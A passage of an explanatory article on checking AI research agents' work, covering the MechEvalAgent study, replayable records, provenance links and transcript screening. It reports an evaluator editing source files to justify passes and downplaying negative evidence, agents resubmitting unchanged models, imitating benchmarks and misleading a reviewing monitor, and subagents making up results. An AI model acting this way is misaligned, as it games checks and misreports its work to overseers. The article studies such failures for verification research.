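| Effect too small to support the conclusion | 6.7% of outputs |

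All twenty outputs by research agents failed the item on uncertainty, as did four of the ten human projects. The groups were otherwise close, with human projects passing 78.9% of the checks, repeated studies 75.0% and open questions 75.7%.

Three human experts applied the same checklist, including the parts that required running code, with one expert for each output. They found 87 issues. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and raised 51 more, mostly about reproducibility, while 20 came from the experts alone. (An appendix to the study gives averages for issues found only by MechEvalAgent that add up to about 137 across the thirty outputs. That is almost the total found by either side, 138, so the label is probably a mistake.)

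The experts took an average of 1.0 hour for a repeated study, 2.3 hours for an open question and 3.35 hours for a human project. MechEvalAgent typically needed less than half an hour for an agent's output and about an hour for a human project.

Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted evaluators, one that could read only the final report and one that could read all the files but couldn't run anything. The full version agreed with the experts on more than 80% of items, while the restricted versions averaged about 45% and failed far more items than the experts did.

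### How far to trust the results

The three experts co-wrote the study. They also rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on every dimension, though outside reviewers might have given lower scores. Only one expert examined each output, so agreement between experts could not be measured. When the expert and MechEvalAgent disagreed, no independent reviewer decided which was right.

This matters most for the 51 additional issues. Some are clearly real, such as the acronym score. But the evaluator and the experts agreed only 30% to 40% of the time on whether code was redundant, so they disagreed on roughly twenty of the thirty outputs. The evaluator flagged code that a research agent had repeated to run on different inputs, and the experts didn't. Redundant code could therefore account for a large part of the 51 issues, and it rarely makes a finding false.

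MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 issues the experts found, which is better evidence that it works than its rate of agreement with them. The checklist gives at most about 620 verdicts for the thirty outputs, leaving out an item that applies only to projects with a demonstration. If each issue is one failed item, the experts marked about 86% of the checks as passed. An evaluator that passed everything would then have agreed with them about as often as MechEvalAgent did, while catching none of the issues.

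The restricted evaluators' 45% is worse than tossing a coin, perhaps partly because of the checklist's design. An evaluator that can read only the report can't tell whether the code runs, yet it has to answer yes or no. If it answers no whenever it can't tell, it will disagree with the experts on most of those items. The result shows that such an evaluator is unreliable, but it probably overstates the benefit of running code. Luo and colleagues report a smaller gain from a different test, in which a language model judged whether research by the two automated systems was flawed. The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

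The failure rates are probably too high. One item requires each block of code to run without error, so a notebook can fail because of a crash that the agent fixed two cells later. The rule for combining runs also raises the rates, because an item fails overall if it fails in any of three runs. If the evaluator wrongly fails a sound item 10% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the item has a 27% chance of failing at least once in three runs (1 − 0.9³). With a majority vote, the chance would be about 3%. When Bai and colleagues tried a majority vote, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%. The item on uncertainty still failed for 80% of outputs, so that problem doesn't depend on the rule.

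The evaluator can also pass work that should fail. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, against its instructions. It also played down negative evidence when the checklist was ambiguous. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and used version control to look for changes, which mostly solved the editing problem. Its bias towards passing is harder to remove. A checker can reduce the effect of this bias by requiring the evaluator to cite a line of code or an output for every pass and failure, then looking up a sample of the citations.

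In his talk on the project, Tan acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to evaluate an evaluator like this one. Planting errors in sound research would be a reasonable start. Someone could shorten a dataset in one output, flip the sign of a result in another and leave a third untouched, then count how many of the changes the evaluator finds and how often it flags the unaltered work.

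## Whether replay makes verification cheaper

Supporters of keeping a full record justify the work mostly by the time it should save reviewers. Goodfire calls human verification the main bottleneck to running more experiments with agents, and recommends well-organised notebooks partly for that reason. Tan also says the bottleneck is reviewing and trusting agents. Both draw on their own experience, and neither has published a measurement of how much time a record saves.

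Goodfire uses "validation debt" to mean the backlog of agents' output awaiting human review. In software the debt is deep, because an agent can build an application too complex for its owners to understand. They then need the agent for every later change, and each change adds more code they don't understand. Goodfire considers the debt from experiments shallow, because an unreviewed result doesn't stop researchers from working on related questions.

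That is true only while nobody builds on the result. Goodfire also says that its researchers often start several follow-up experiments right after a first success. Suppose five follow-ups start from the hypothetical agent's claim that patching head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by 1.2. When someone finds the ten missing sentences, all five need to be rechecked. A good record limits the damage, because researchers can search the saved prompts and code to find which runs used the wrong number.

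### Where the time goes

To check a finding, someone has to reconstruct what the agent did, run it again, and judge whether the result supports the conclusion. The minutes below are invented to illustrate how a record could affect the time each step takes for the claim about head 9.9.

| Work | Report only | Report and full record |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the experiment | 60 | 20 |
| Running it again | 50 | 10 |
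| Judging the conclusion | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 90 |

A checker who has only the report has to work out the direction of the patch, the token position and the averaging rule, or ask the researcher and wait for an answer. The record contains all three details, but the checker has to find them. At fourteen tool calls per component, an agent that studies a circuit of 26 heads makes about 364 calls, and only a few of them matter for any one claim.

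*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that ordinary logs are a poor tool for this search. They list actions and outputs, but not why the agent made a choice or how a piece of evidence supports a claim. The paper proposes instead a graph that explicitly links each claim to the evidence behind it. Such links would shorten the search. But if the agent writes them, the checker should treat them as cautiously as the agent's other explanations, and still has to confirm that each one leads to the right experiment.

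The saving on running the experiment is the most certain of the three. A pinned environment prevents most of the package errors that stop old notebooks from running. The run takes as long on the GPU as before, but nobody has to watch it.

Replay does not make it easier to judge the conclusion. Rerunning the knockout of the name mover heads, for example, does not reveal the backup heads. A record can also make judging slower. If the transcript contains ninety-nine inputs on which the effect did not appear, the checker has to weigh them, while someone who reads only the report sees the one success. That reader finishes sooner but is more likely to be wrong, so hours per check alone are a poor measure of a record's value.

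### When recording pays

Let f be the share of runs that someone checks, s the time a record saves on each check, and r the time it takes to record one run. Recording saves time overall when

f × s > r

In the illustrative table above, s is 60 minutes. Suppose a researcher spends eight hours setting up the logging and the pinned environment, and then three minutes on each run. Over 100 runs, r is 480/100 + 3 = 7.8 minutes, so recording saves time overall if people check more than 13% of the runs. Over ten runs, r is 51 minutes and the threshold rises to 85%. A small project is therefore better off borrowing a set-up than building one.

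The researcher usually has to decide what to save before knowing which findings will matter. The transcript, package list and data are worth saving for every run, but the short final notebook can be written once someone wants to use the finding. If several people check the same run, f is the average number of checks per run and can be greater than one, so recording is much easier to justify for a published finding than for a quick trial.

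The formula leaves out the errors that a record helps people catch, which could easily matter more than the checking time it saves. Suppose a quarter of findings contain a serious error, each missed error wastes twenty hours of later work, and a record raises the chance of catching an error from 50% to 90%. Each check then saves another 0.25 × 0.4 × 20 = 2 hours on average, twice the hour it saves directly.

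### Checking a hundred findings

In the MechEvalAgent study by Bai and colleagues, experts took an average of about 1.65 hours to review a research agent's output. MechEvalAgent took under half an hour but missed 23% of the issues the experts found. These figures allow a rough estimate of review time and missed issues for a larger batch.

If 100 findings had issues at the same rate as the 30 outputs in the study, experts would find about 290 issues. MechEvalAgent would find 223 of these, miss 67, and report 170 that the experts did not. Someone would have to check which of the 393 reported issues are real. The table is based on ten minutes per reported issue.

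| Who checks | Human hours | Machine hours | Expert-found issues missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts check all 100 | 165 | 0 | 0, by definition |
| MechEvalAgent alone | 0 | Up to 50 | 67 |
| MechEvalAgent, and a person looks up every issue it raises | 66 | Up to 50 | 67 |
| Experts check 20 chosen at random; MechEvalAgent and a person handle the other 80 | 85 | Up to 40 | 53 |

The ten minutes per issue is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 25 minutes, looking up every issue would take as long as having experts check all hundred findings. The record probably helps most with these lookups, because an issue that cites a line of code or a notebook output takes far less time to settle than a remark that the evidence is weak.

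The zero in the first row makes the experts look more thorough than they were, because they overlooked some genuine problems that MechEvalAgent found. The estimate also leaves out reruns of the agent, which would add a thousand runs at ten per finding. It can't show how much time a record saves, because the experts had the code and data for every output during the 1.65 hours, and Bai and colleagues didn't time anyone working without a record.

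### What people do with the evidence they get

No published study appears to have timed people checking the same findings from interpretability agents with and without a replayable record. The closest experiments use simpler tasks, and most test whether people check an AI system's answer faster when they can see where it came from.

*HANSEL* (2026) describes an interface that shows interactive evidence for the answers of web agents, which look things up by operating a browser. People who used it reached correct answers faster and with less effort than people with a baseline interface. They finished without leaving the interface in 23 of 46 trials, compared with 2 of 42 for the baseline. Some participants also replayed the agent's recorded steps by hand in a browser. The timing covers only trials that ended in a correct answer, so it excludes quick checks that ended in a wrong one. A fact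 on a web page is much easier to confirm than a claim about what an attention head does.

Extra evidence can save time by making people less critical. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI-generated answers, 70% of which were correct. One group had only the source PDF, while two others had automated tools that supplied supporting information. Both tools made people faster. But the group that got its supporting information from a language model also trusted the answers more and accepted more of them, so it may have been faster partly because its members were less critical.

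Under time pressure, people may not open the evidence. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in AI answers about research papers to their sources, and asked participants to finish in around twenty minutes. Many barely used the links, and one said the time limit led them to rely on the AI more and check less. A reviewer with a hundred findings to check is under similar pressure.

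The amount of evidence matters too. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) presents BLIP, a system that picks out the parts of a document behind a model's answer. Its eight participants thought BLIP showed the right amount of information 82% of the time, but they found long extracts hard to interpret even when BLIP had included nothing unnecessary. Without extracts, they often fell back on keyword search. A complete transcript is far longer than these extracts, so it needs an index or a short final notebook in front of it.

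*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) is closer to interpretability work, because its participants checked analyses that an AI system had written as code. The researchers watched analysts from a software company. Some relied mainly on the code and the account of what it did, others relied mainly on the data, and many combined the two. A record that keeps the code but drops the intermediate results would suit only some of these analysts. The researchers didn't test whether the evidence saved the analysts time.

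A direct test would be easy to design but time-consuming to run. Researchers could plant errors in some findings, give half the reviewers only the report and the other half the report with its record, and measure the time taken and the errors caught. If checking times had a standard deviation of one hour, detecting a saving of half an hour with 80% power would take about 63 checks in each group. At 1.65 hours per check, that is over 200 hours of expert time.

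### Linking each number to its code

Some research systems try to spare readers the search through the record by linking every statement to its source. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, which takes a dataset and writes a complete paper about it. A reader who clicks on a number in the results reaches the table it came from, then the output file behind the table, then the lines of code that produced the file. If the model calculated the number from others, for example by converting units, the link goes first to a note with the formula. A program checks that every number has a link and matches the link's target.

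Ifargan and colleagues let the system choose its own research questions, vetted ten of its papers by hand, and found major errors in two. The tables matched the output of the analysis in all ten. One of the two flawed papers drew conclusions that went beyond a correct analysis, and the other's analysis was wrong. Links would have worked in both papers. In the second, they would have led a reader to the faulty code without marking it as faulty. The system ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its error rate is out of date, but a newer model can overstate a correct result just as easily. Ifargan and colleagues produced these ten papers before they added the links and don't report how long the vetting took, so their study can't show whether links speed it up.

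Kosmos, a newer system from Edison Scientific, cites a notebook or a published paper for every statement in its reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| From data analysis | 85.5% |
| From the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

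The scientists didn't see Kosmos's code or citations. They did their own analyses and literature searches, so this tested the statements but not their links. Interpretation statements were the least accurate, although the percentages imply that there were only 19 of them, 11 of which were accurate. Links also help least with these statements, because a reader can open both sources, find them correct, and still have to decide whether they support the claim together.

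A Kosmos report contains three or four accounts of discoveries with about 25 claims each. At the overall accuracy, 15 to 21 of those 75 to 100 claims would be wrong, and the links don't show which. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that scientists who know the field need a lot of time to find the valuable discoveries, even though they can trace every claim.

An automatic check of the links can do some of this work if it does more than search for the number. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run, like the neuron's +0.13 that came from the translation part alone. Because these values exist somewhere in the agent's files, a program that only searches for them accepts almost all of them. A stricter program, which had to establish where each number came from,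 was rarely wrong when it certified a claim, but it failed to certify many claims that did have a source. People could skip the certified numbers but would still have to trace the rest by hand.

Even a perfect check covers only what was checked. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) argues that no procedure can decide in general whether a checked file matches the claim its author meant to make, so a person has to stay involved. In a small trial of the paper's method, an ambiguous claim was provable under one reading and false under another. The phrase "across the dataset" is ambiguous in the same way. The saved loop over ten sentences supports the claim if "the dataset" means those ten, but rerunning the loop cannot settle how the agent's reader will understand the phrase.

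### Screening 1,601 transcripts

With enough agents, nobody can read every record, however well organised. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that invented and tested ways of training models to be less deceptive, less sycophantic and so on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, so an hour of a person's checking cost about as much as 37 hours of an agent's work.

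Much of the checking took place before each experiment. The agent wrote a short paper describing its method, without results, and the system froze the text so that the agent couldn't change its explanation afterwards. One monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data. Another compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way or if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. Any later edit to the code required new approval. This automates the comparison of plan and code for every run, and it gives anyone who wants to check a method a few pages to start from.

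After the runs, a monitor scanned all the transcripts for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 read each suspicious one in full to check whether the agent had cheated. The final count was 39 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it had built training data to imitate the benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewing model about its plan. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among those Chen and colleagues reported as the best.

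Neither the main text nor Anthropic's summary mentions a person reading any of the 39, or a sample of the other 1,562. The same model ran the agents and judged them, so it may have missed the same things in both roles. Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its reasoning, so Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating. It warns that this might not hold for future models.

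At 1.65 hours each, a person could have checked the 39 flagged transcripts in about 64 hours, compared with about 2,640 hours for all 1,601. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would help estimate how many cases the monitor missed, but the sample has to be large. If a person read 100 and found no cheating, the true rate among the unflagged transcripts could still be as high as 3% with 95% confidence, or about 46 missed cases, which is more than the monitor found.

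The screening also checked only for cheating. An agent that shortened a dataset for a trial and forgot to restore it hasn't cheated, so a monitor with these instructions could reasonably pass its transcript.

### Two reproducible papers that their reviewers rejected

Research can be poor even when its record is nearly complete. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, each had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

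The agents' work was unusually good by the standards of playback and re-execution. They did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and provided a single script to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Subagents had made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case.

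The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had to design an alarm that would use the internal values of a model that makes predictions from tables to detect when the model's accuracy had dropped on new data. The agent tried a handful of signals, found that none beat existing methods, and concluded that the internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap", since a few failures don't show that every other signal would fail. The other paper was about controlling a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. Its reviewer, David Africa, objected that the agent seemed to have picked the traits by hand, had barely justified its small training set, and had used a measure that might be circular.

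Running the script again would have returned the same results and resolved none of these objections. Kirgis and colleagues say they covered only two papers because grading at this depth takes experts days. The agents had made the experiments easy to rerun, so nearly all the remaining work was in judging them. The agents' writing added to that work, since both reviewers found the papers hard to follow even after the researchers had asked the agents for a more readable version.

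AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms while the agents were still working, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. This is little evidence of good judgement, because both papers were weak and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

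Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were grading, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex had similar weaknesses, so the choice of model and harness probably doesn't explain the result. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

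The logs did record how little time each agent spent exploring approaches, which could have shortened the reviewers' work. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. A reviewer who saw those figures before reading any of the experiments would have had good reason to doubt a claim that no approach could work.
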